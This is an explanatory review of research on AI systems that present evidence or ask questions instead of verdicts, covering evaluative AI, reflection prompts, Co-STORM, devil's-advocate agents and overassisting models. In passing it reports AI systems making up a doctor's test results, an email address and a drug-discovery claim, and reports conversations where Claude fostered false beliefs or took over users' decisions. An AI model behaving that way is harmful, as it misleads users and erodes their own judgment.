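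### One diagnosis, two ways

Miller's example is a doctor examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. Suppose the system's most likely diagnosis is basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer that rarely spreads. A system that recommends and explains would give this diagnosis and cite the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding. If the doctor asked why it was not melanoma, the system would give reasons against melanoma.

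An evaluative system would highlight three plausible diagnoses: basal cell carcinoma, melanoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). A doctor who selected basal cell carcinoma would see the same four points in its favour, but also three against it: the lesion is asymmetric, it itches, and its colour has recently changed. Asymmetry and a change of colour are warning signs of melanoma, which is much more dangerous, so the doctor might look at the evidence for melanoma next and then order a biopsy.

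The system still steers the doctor, because it has played down four of the seven diagnoses. If one of those four is correct, the doctor may never look at the evidence for it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Miller was partly responding to an experiment on cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

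| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing, which made people think first, reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse with it when the AI was right, which offset most of their gain when the AI was wrong. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI misjudged than people who had no AI.

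Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance, and no single forcing design stood out. Their claim that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most is therefore a little too strong. There is firmer evidence that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, though this is a correlation.

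Miller objects that cognitive forcing delays the recommendation but still gives one. Other researchers have tried to improve the delay. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a design that unlocks generative AI once the user has visibly worked on the task, rather than after a fixed time. It compares this design with an equally long delay that doesn't depend on what the user does, which should show whether the user's work has an effect beyond that of the wait.

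### A first test with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, without a prediction.

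The model measured each piece of evidence by comparing how common a feature is under one hypothesis and under the others. In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of the rest. That makes being new three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or about +1.1. If 10% of high-priced houses are in a certain district, compared with 40% of the rest, the ratio is a quarter and the weight is about −1.4. The two weights for a new house in that district add up to −0.3, which is slightly against a high price, and a prediction of "not high" alone would not show how close the evidence was.

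| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence that their answer was right and whether it was right, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two and took no longer. But the improvement was small, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group.

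The scores were poor partly because Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. This is a sensible way to study overreliance, but it favours a design that keeps people from following the model. The evaluative group was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the group that saw predictions when the model was right, and avoided the model's mistake 20.6 points more often when it was wrong. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price, these figures from the table imply that the two designs would be equally accurate with a model that was wrong about 24% of the time. Showing the prediction would be better with a more accurate model. Some people who rejected a wrong prediction must have chosen the other wrong price, so the true break-even error rate is probably higher. People might also treat a more reliable model differently.

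Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one, so everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high. But when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, people noticed the uncertainty and thought about which features mattered most, as Miller had hoped.

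### A second test without a gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea with a model that was right 75% of the time. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence on each side.

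The evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, at 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only the model's estimate. The differences among the five groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI did harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. People in the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only the model's estimate, but they did not find the task more demanding.

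Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time. When asked how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers, while people without AI mentioned 3.1. Kornowicz suspects the evaluative group had handed over some of the thinking to the AI, although they may have described the AI's evidence instead of the facts.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. The model in the second was wrong about a quarter of the time, and the house-price results suggest that the two designs would perform equally well at close to that error rate. The income task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Miller's proposal should help more when there are several options, as in the skin example.

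Neither experiment used experts, for whom Miller intended the approach. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, cite a study in which physicians valued seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis. The physicians became more confident in their decisions but hardly more accurate, so the added confidence is a doubtful benefit.

### Explanations that teach without hiding the verdict

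An AI can also improve people's own judgment while giving a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates for her.

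An ordinary explanation listed everything that made Pilates suitable, such as being low intensity and possible to do indoors and in groups. A contrastive explanation compared Pilates with the answer most people would give, resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for Natalie's flexibility. It therefore covered only the point people were likely to have missed. To predict the likely wrong answer, the researchers trained a separate model on choices that other people had made without help.

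Participants made five choices alone, 14 with their assigned kind of help, and five more alone. In the last five, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who never had AI help. These figures adjust for how well people did at the start. The advantage over ordinary explanations was 0.35 SD. While the AI was available, the two kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy (56% and 58%) and the same overreliance (58%).

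Another group had to choose before seeing a contrastive explanation of their own answer. They did not learn reliably more than people given ordinary explanations, and they felt less competent and less free in their choices than people whose likely mistake the system had predicted. A correction seems easier to accept when it concerns what "many people" would choose. The learning test came immediately after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted.

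### Reflection machines

A reflection machine is a system that questions a decision-maker about a pending decision, including any recommendation from a computer. Fischer and colleagues (2025) derived ten types of question for it from a classification of Socratic questions and a list of questions people commonly ask about AI systems. In the table's examples, a system recommends surgery for a patient with chronic back pain.

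| Subject of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | When was the patient's last operation, and where on the spine? |
| Its relevance | Is the patient's age worth focusing on? |
| The data behind the system | Is anything important missing from it? |
| The reasoning | Which findings count against surgery? |
| Alternatives | Have similar patients had a different treatment? |
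| The decision-maker's assumptions | Does the recommendation match what you expected? |
| Other people's preferences | Does the patient want to avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | Could the operation have unintended effects? |
| Ways to change the prediction | Could the patient become more hopeful about recovery? |
| The system's thresholds | Would you decide the same if the patient were three years older? |

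In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for such patients. It imitates a system that clinicians already use, which predicts how well three treatments would work, and adds five questions. To generate one of them, the program looks for the smallest change to the patient's details that has the largest effect on the prediction. For one patient, it found that changing the expectation of recovery from "no" to "yes" would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%, and asked whether that change was possible. This question might prompt a useful conversation with the patient. But hopeful patients may do better for other reasons, such as being less ill, so making someone more hopeful might not have the predicted effect.

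Six spine specialists who saw the prototype generally thought its questions would not help them much. They already considered some of the points, such as earlier operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they thought the questions could remind them to check something at the end of a long day, or stop a novice from simply accepting the prediction. For example, the system counts an earlier operation against surgery without considering its date, although one from 20 years ago may hardly matter. These were interviews, so they do not show whether the questions would change anyone's decisions.

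The researchers also used a language model to write questions, but a few mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patients' data. A doctor could waste time looking for the missing result, or assume it had influenced the prediction.

A small experiment on AI-written questions had discouraging results. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. People answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again with one of six kinds of additional support. One kind was reflective questions from the AI. These did not significantly improve accuracy, and the researchers report that the extra scrutiny the questions prompted lowered trust.

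Lower trust is not necessarily bad, because some people trusted the AI too much. When it was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time. With only 18 people per kind of support, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The paper is also inconsistent about what improved accuracy. According to its abstract, text explanations did, but according to its results, visual ones did. People had already seen the AI's answer, so the experiment did not test asking questions instead of giving an answer.

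How a system asks may also matter. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomized trial of an AI agent that guided people's reflection and asked for a decision at each step. When people hesitated, it asked again, and those who faced more of these demands had more doubts afterwards. People who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed. The agent's instructions also called for gently challenging questions, but it almost never asked any.

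### What withholding a verdict costs

The strongest objection to evaluative AI is that an assistant that is more accurate than its user should recommend an answer. Buçinca and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that people with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so they already lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In the exercise experiment, people alone were right about 30% of the time and the AI 71%. Withholding the AI's recommendation would probably have led people to give many more wrong answers. Current models are more accurate at many tasks than the ones in these experiments, so the objection is stronger now than when Miller wrote.

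An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose people always accept a correct verdict. When the assistant gives only evidence and questions, they reach the right answer in 90% of the cases it has analysed correctly. When its analysis is wrong, a novice notices and corrects 10% of the mistakes with a verdict and 20% without one. A capable but easily swayed user corrects 20% with a verdict and 60% without one.

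| Assistant's mistakes per 100 decisions | User | Right decisions with a verdict | Right decisions with inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Novice | 91 | 83 |
| 10 | Capable | 92 | 87 |
| 30 | Novice | 73 | 69 |
| 30 | Capable | 76 | 81 |

In the last row, the capable user accepts the 70 correct verdicts and corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for 76 right decisions in 100. With inquiry, the same user decides correctly in 63 of the 70 cases where the assistant is right and 18 of the 30 where it is wrong, for a total of 81. The two designs are equally good for this user when the assistant is wrong 20% of the time. For the novice, the assistant has to be wrong 50% of the time before inquiry does as well. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, the capable user makes 9 fewer right decisions in 100 with inquiry. When the AI is always wrong, as with the rigged search summary, people do better without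 its verdict.

The benefit of leaving out a recommendation depends on how many more mistakes users catch without one, so it doesn't simply rise or fall with their ability to spot errors. A novice catches few either way, and an expert who already catches 90% of wrong recommendations has little left to gain. Inquiry helps most when people know enough to find the mistake but stop looking once they have an answer.

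The example so far covers only decisions made with the assistant. Suppose the capable user will later have to decide alone, and practising with inquiry raises their unassisted accuracy from 60% to 65%. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, inquiry leads to 5 fewer right decisions than the verdict over the first 100 assisted decisions. The 5-point gain makes up for that loss after 100 decisions alone. The verdict is therefore better for someone who will make only 20 decisions alone, while inquiry is better for a trainee with a career ahead, or for someone whose few unassisted decisions will be emergencies that matter far more than the practice cases.

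However, this calculation assumes that people must give up the recommendation to learn, and the results for contrastive explanations suggest otherwise. These explanations improved people's later choices by 8 percentage points over ordinary explanations, with no reliable loss of accuracy. A designer who wants to build skill should therefore compare inquiry with a recommendation that comes with a good explanation, though nobody has tested evaluative AI against contrastive explanations.

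A better argument for inquiry is that an assistant may be less accurate about a particular case than its average accuracy suggests. The back-pain system has no information about how long ago the operation was or whether the patient could spend weeks recovering, but a clinician knows these things or can ask. Miller would add that a person accountable for a decision needs to understand the reasons for it. That is true, but a doctor is also accountable to a patient who went undiagnosed because the system did not report a cancer it had identified.

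An assistant could instead give a verdict when it is confident and only evidence when it is not. Kornowicz cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong advice when the AI showed its recommendation only when it was more likely to be right. In the invented example, this would keep most of the correct verdicts and leave the capable user to examine the doubtful cases. This works only if the assistant is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In the house-price experiment, the model was confident about three of the six houses it got wrong, so it would have given wrong verdicts on those three.

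## Exploring an unfamiliar subject with an assistant

An assistant can set out the evidence for and against each option only after someone has listed the options. People who are new to a subject often can't list them, because they don't yet know what to ask. Some research tools therefore raise questions on the user's behalf, and others ask the user questions.

People who tried Co-STORM, one of these tools, thought it showed them more things they hadn't considered than a search engine or a chatbot did, but the tests did not measure whether they learned more. The evidence on groups is even weaker. An AI that managed the discussion improved decisions in one large experiment but not in another.

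### The sensemaking loop

Research on sensemaking helps show where such questions could come in. In *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) defined sensemaking as a search for a representation, such as a table or a timeline, that holds information in a form that answers a particular question. Two of those colleagues, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, later studied intelligence analysts, partly through the analysts' descriptions of their own thinking, according to Rojo's slides on *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*. Their 2005 model is a loop in which analysts search for material, collect what looks useful, organise it, and build an account that explains it. After testing the account, they often return to an earlier step.

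Suppose a councillor wants to know why shops in the town centre are closing. They search for shop closures, save articles about rents and online shopping, sort these into a table of causes, and conclude that rents are to blame. To test this, they look for a nearby town where rents rose just as much. If its shops are still open, the councillor has to search again. The main cause might be one they never thought to look up, such as the hospital and its staff moving to the edge of town.

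An assistant could help the councillor at three points. During the search, it could show an article about the hospital even though the query did not ask for one. When the councillor sorts the articles, it could point out that none of them covers who used to shop there. When the councillor settles on rents as the explanation, it could ask what else changed before the shops closed. The last two suggestions work even if the assistant knows nothing about the hospital, but the councillor then has to find out about it without the assistant's help.

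A chat window alone does little to help someone new to a subject. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of tools for exploring data, mentions a study in which knowledgeable participants enjoyed asking a system questions, while those who knew less did not "know what to ask".

### A panel discussion the user can join

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes Co-STORM, a system built on GPT-4o that lets the user listen while simulated experts ask the questions. The user names a topic, and the system looks up background and generates three experts with different perspectives. For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of biological molecules, it generated an expert in AI, a geneticist and a molecular biologist.

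The experts speak in turn. Each one first decides whether to ask or answer a question. To answer, it searches the web and cites what it finds. Without a moderator, the experts tend to add ever finer details to the same point, so after two answers in a row a moderator asks a new question based on material that the experts' searches returned but nobody has used.

To choose among this material, the moderator scores each source by its similarity to the topic and to the search question that returned it. In practice, similarity runs from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The moderator multiplies the similarity to the topic by 1 minus the similarity to the question, then takes the square root. Suppose the councillor's experts have searched for how much shop rents have risen. An article on rents might have a similarity of 0.8 to the topic and 0.9 to the question, for a score of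 √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.28. An article on the hospital's move might have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, for a score of √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. The moderator would then ask about the hospital, but only if one of the searches had returned that article.

The user can speak at any time. Co-STORM then searches for information about what they said, picks a new panel to suit it and carries on. If the user says nothing, the discussion continues without them. Meanwhile, Co-STORM files each piece of information under a heading in a mind map beside the conversation, and divides any heading that collects more than ten pieces. When the user has heard enough, Co-STORM writes a report with citations, using the map as its outline.

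In the AlphaFold 3 discussion that Jiang and colleagues published, the moderator first asked what better predictions of how proteins bind to DNA and RNA might reveal about gene control. The user then turned to practical applications. Later the moderator brought up self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out, and the user moved on to the economic impact. A newcomer would be unlikely to ask about a topic like self-driving laboratories.

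The same discussion contains an error that a newcomer would probably miss. The simulated pharmaceutical expert credits AlphaFold 3 with helping to find a possible drug for liver cancer. That work came out in 2023, the year before AlphaFold 3, and used an earlier version of AlphaFold. The expert then presents a molecule from the same project as another example.

### What people's ratings of Co-STORM leave out

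Jiang and colleagues first tested Co-STORM on 100 topics that real people had wanted to research, with GPT-4o simulating the user. They compared Co-STORM with a chatbot that searches the web and with a system that writes a report and then answers questions about it. A language model built for grading scored the final reports from 1 to 5.

| System | Breadth | Depth | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.50 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
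| Report, then questions | 3.61 | 3.43 | 2.50 |
| Co-STORM | 3.79 | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Co-STORM with one expert | 3.75 | 3.77 | 2.93 |
| Co-STORM without the moderator | 3.69 | 3.41 | 2.89 |

Co-STORM scored higher than both comparison systems in depth and novelty, and the differences were statistically significant. Without the moderator, it lost its advantage in depth over the report-writing system but kept about 70% of its advantage in novelty. This is surprising because the moderator is meant to bring up unexpected material.

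The novelty scores may be unreliable. The researchers compared automatic grades for individual discussion turns with people's grades on five qualities, and novelty was the only one where the agreement could have been due to chance. The simulated user is also a poor stand-in for a newcomer, because GPT-4o was probably trained on text about most of these topics.

In the user test, 20 volunteers researched one topic with Co-STORM and a related one with either Google Search or the chatbot. The results cover 19 of the volunteers.

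| Average rating out of 5 | Google Search | Co-STORM (same 10 people) | Chatbot | Co-STORM (same 9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things I hadn't thought about | 2.70 | 3.90 | 2.78 | 3.78 |
| Breadth | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
| Depth | 3.10 | 4.00 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 4.22 |

The differences in the first row are statistically significant, as is the difference in breadth between Co-STORM and the chatbot. Seven of the ten people who compared Co-STORM with Google Search preferred Co-STORM overall, as did seven of the nine who compared it with the chatbot. Four of the 19 participants thought the chatbot followed instructions better when they had a clear target.

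These ratings are reasonable evidence that Co-STORM shows people things they had not considered. But newcomers can judge whether information is new to them much more easily than whether it is true or important. The volunteers had goals such as finding an unusual angle for a news story or preparing a talk, but nobody assessed any resulting story or talk. The volunteers also weren't asked to explain the subject without help or to list the questions they would now ask a real expert.

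Participants also found that Co-STORM took less effort, and one praised it for allowing "almost full automation". This helps someone who only needs the report, but it also has a drawback for someone who wants to understand the subject, because Co-STORM can do the searching, organising and writing while the user just watches. Users exercise judgment mainly when they redirect the discussion. Someone who wanted a larger part could stop at the mind map and write their own account, although participants judged that the map accurately tracked the discussion only 71% of the time.

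A later tool, *KnowledgeTrail* (2025), leaves more of the choice to the user. It presents a subject as a timeline, with a button that produces a list of questions, and the user picks one to pursue. Its researchers compared it with ChatGPT running the same underlying model, so any difference must come from the design. However, their questionnaire measured how much people enjoyed the tool and how well they felt it supported exploration, not what they understood. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025) still calls the effect of language models on learning in this kind of search "largely unexplored".

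### Assistants that question the user

Some unfamiliar questions are about the user's own life, and no search can settle them. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. They recruited 80 people and analysed results from 78. One group wrote their thoughts in a text box. The others exchanged at least ten messages with one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's o1-mini.

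If a participant asked how to decide, one chatbot would only ask questions, such as which values mattered most to them. Another would give advice as a long list of strategies. The third would do both, briefly suggesting things to think about, such as what the person would be willing to give up for a while, and then asking which parts of their life were non-negotiable.

Two raters who did not know each person's group counted the reasons and strategies people discussed. People whose chatbot both asked questions and gave advice discussed significantly more of these than any other group. They also revealed more about themselves than people who only got advice. Some people who only got questions found them hard to answer and felt they "weren't really going anywhere". Eight of the 20 who only got advice complained that the messages were too long or overloaded, compared with three of the 19 who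 got both.

This suggests that a question works better when it comes with something to react to. But a longer list of reasons may not lead to a better decision, and nobody followed up on what people decided. The raters may also have given people credit for strategies the chatbot suggested, though then we might expect the advice-only group to have done well too. The groups did not differ in how deeply people said they had thought. The "expert" advice came from the language model, not an expert.

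Park and colleagues then built a chatbot that did draw on experts. Gradschool.chat used information about a professor to help students and junior researchers think about their research interests. GPT-4 drafted answers to six questions about the professor's research and mentoring, and the professor checked them. The site opened in November 2023 with eight professors, one of whom soon withdrew after the chatbot made up an email address. Over eight days, 173 people held 223 conversations.

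The site invited people to start with their own interests, and the chatbot ended most of its messages with a question. Yet in about two-thirds of the conversations (150), people shared nothing about themselves. They typically asked around three questions, mostly about the professor, and left. People who discussed their own work sent about six messages, and conversations that centred on the user tended to get better ratings. But keen applicants probably had more to say and more reason to continue anyway.

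Park and colleagues write that most users ended up treating the assistant as an ordinary source of answers, and they blame habits formed with other chatbots. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened with Khanmigo. But the figures do not show that people started to reflect and then gave up, and many may have wanted answers from the beginning. Offering users a choice of professors also encourages them to ask about those professors.

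Some of those questions deserved an answer. One user, who wanted to know whether a professor's interests matched their own, wrote, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" The chatbot could have offered a tentative opinion on the match and asked what the user thought of it. Others tried to get it to rate their chances of admission, which it could hardly have known and had instructions not to rate. Even so, about 65% of the 179 ratings users gave were positive.

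### An AI devil's advocate for groups

A group can know more than any of its members, but people may keep quiet about what they know or agree too soon. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view to prevent this, as a provocation does for a single reader. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a GPT-3.5 devil's advocate on 350 people in 120 groups of two or three.

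Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw one from a separate AI model, and then discussed the case. In some groups the devil's advocate argued against the model's prediction, and in others it argued against the majority's. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout. A control group had no devil's advocate.

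Groups made significantly more accurate predictions than the control group only when the devil's advocate argued against the model throughout the discussion. The gain was about half an extra correct prediction out of eight, by a rough calculation from the published figures, with a margin of error from almost zero to about one. Because the p-value was .047 and the researchers tested four versions, this result could easily be due to chance.

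No version significantly changed overreliance, meaning how often groups followed the model when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained the model without data on Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of those in the test. Groups most needed to doubt the model on these cases, but the gain in accuracy came mainly from the other defendants. The devil's advocate had no information about the gap in the training data, so it had no particular basis for challenging the model more on these cases.

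The devil's advocate had little effect on workload. But the groups that argued with it the most, and made the best predictions, rated their own performance the lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control group did (3.82 vs. 4.41 out of 5). People seem to have underrated help that felt like an argument. Some groups also got tired of the devil's advocate repeating itself, and one member proposed to "let the devil dance by its own".

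### Getting group members to share what they know

Two later experiments come closer to shared analysis because each group member had facts the others lacked. The group had to combine these facts to identify the best option. In both experiments, an AI managed the discussion without knowing the facts or the right answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups chose a city to host a sporting event. The AI encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups chose a candidate for an academic job. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate.

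| | Choosing a city | Choosing a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,475, in 281 groups | 414, in 138 groups |
| Decision-makers per group | 5 | 3 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city | Different candidates |
| Right choice without AI | 31% | 32.6% |
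| Right choice with AI | 23% | 56.5% |
| Effect on workload | None detected | None detected |

The drop from 31% to 23% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 32.6% to 56.5% probably isn't. The newer model and better timing may explain why the AI helped only in the hiring task. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Members who all start out favouring the same wrong city have little reason to question it, whereas those who favour different candidates have to compare their reasons.

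The AI in the city experiment got people to share more. Groups with it mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of groups, compared with 39%. But Alsobay and colleagues calculated that 60% of the groups without help would have chosen the right city if they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned. Those groups had enough facts but weighed them badly. The AI helped people collect facts, but weighing them comes later in the sensemaking loop. Participants also found the AI more distracting than a human facilitator, perhaps because its messages averaged 79 words and the human's averaged nine.

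Part of the gain in the hiring experiment may come from groups agreeing more often, rather than from more people working out the right answer. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct, and gave its members a bonus, only if all three chose the best candidate, and the AI made unanimous votes much more likely. The experiment also can't show whether the devil's advocate helped, because every group with AI had access to summaries and prompts as well. Groups did equally well whether the AI wrote to everyone or to each member privately, but people preferred the shared version. Some disliked that the private version told each member something different.

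These three experiments are weak evidence for using an assistant in real group inquiry. In each, strangers worked together in a text chat for a single session, using material the researchers supplied. None involved a team that had to find and interpret its own evidence over days or weeks.

Members of real teams also differ in power. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways for an AI to help a junior member who disagrees with the majority. The AI either writes its own counterarguments or rewords arguments that the junior member sends privately and presents them as its own. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but the reworded arguments often made participants feel less safe and less satisfied, even though they were meant to protect the person who disagreed.

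In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members had mixed feelings about an AI devil's advocate. One felt less isolated, because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the AI wouldn't change the decision, the group might as well save the energy and decide without it.

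## Training and instructing general assistants to inquire with users

Co-STORM and the fencing tutor are designed to ask questions, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has to work out in each conversation whether a question would help more than an answer, and its training tends to favour answering.

Training can also reward an assistant for asking questions that lead to better conversations. In one experiment, people who wrote documents with an assistant trained this way were more satisfied and finished sooner, but nobody tested whether they reasoned better. OpenAI and Anthropic also instruct their models, through written rules, to support users' own thinking, and both companies admit that the models do not always follow these rules.

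### Why a question loses to an answer

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers traditionally collect pairs of replies to the same message and record which one a rater prefers. They then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones, often using a second model, called a preference model, that predicts the raters' choices.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the owner of the broken washing machine. One recommends a new machine and gives good reasons, and the other asks whether the pump hums. The question could save the owner the price of a new machine, but only after they listen to the pump, report back and clean the filter. The rater sees none of this, so the recommendation looks more helpful.

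Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this bias in the models of the time. They took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of that person's messages, given the conversation so far. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of people's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question. In the English lessons, though, it asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

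To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on a popular set of preference data. As training went on, the model less often asked or acknowledged something at the same points as people did. Follow-up questions became rarer but clarifying questions became slightly more common, so the main change was that the model asked at the wrong times.

The preference data somewhat discouraged questions, which appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This gap is modest, and some replies with questions may have been rejected because they misunderstood the request. The preferences came from an AI system rather than from people, but Shaikh and colleagues found similar declines in models that other researchers had trained on human preferences.

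Simply telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary raised follow-up questions in emotional support conversations from 11% of its messages to 42%, far above the human rate. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched people's slightly less well than chance. Study modes also add instructions to a general model, so they have to overcome the same problem.

### Newer models still step in early

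A benchmark from July 2026 suggests that models newer than those of 2023 also help too soon. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as assistants to a "student", a smaller language model that wrote out its reasoning as it attempted 1,500 mathematics problems, programming problems and brain teasers. The assistant received this reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece it could either wait or send its one message of help.

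The models sent a message in 90% of cases, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. Instructing them to step in only if truly necessary made little difference. Fifty people also helped the same student with 30 of the brain teasers, and the table compares the models with the 25 who worked under the same conditions.

| On 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message | 74% | 94% |
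| Share of the student's reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Sent a message when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that gave the answer without a full explanation | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Messages that came close to the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |

The models revealed more than people did, and much earlier. But the paper's claim in its abstract that models, unlike people, "tend to provide complete solutions rather than targeted hints" is too strong, since about 80% of the models' messages stopped short of the answer. The human figure for full solutions also rests on only about six messages.

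Some of the early help was probably sensible. This student solved only 14% of the brain teasers alone, so when a model stepped in immediately, the student usually did need help. Models that were shown the student's whole attempt and told whether it was correct stepped in less than 3% of the time when the student had succeeded. A real tutor doesn't have that information in advance but can get some of it by waiting, as people did.

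The models' messages fixed more of the student's answers than they made wrong, but they did not reliably help the student with related new problems. This is weak evidence about human learners because the student was a language model that could see the earlier conversation, and seeing its own earlier attempt did not reliably help it either.

### What users give a thumbs up

Companies can also learn from the ratings that users give in ordinary use, but these too may favour an assistant that takes over. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations that could give users false beliefs or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation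 in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged.

Users had rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, judgments or actions.

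Ratings were well below average, however, when conversations showed signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments, often with regret. Some who had sent messages Claude drafted said things like "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, presumably because those users had not noticed that the beliefs were false. A thumbs up is therefore a poor guide to whether Claude should have made the decision, because most people give it before they know how the decision turned out.

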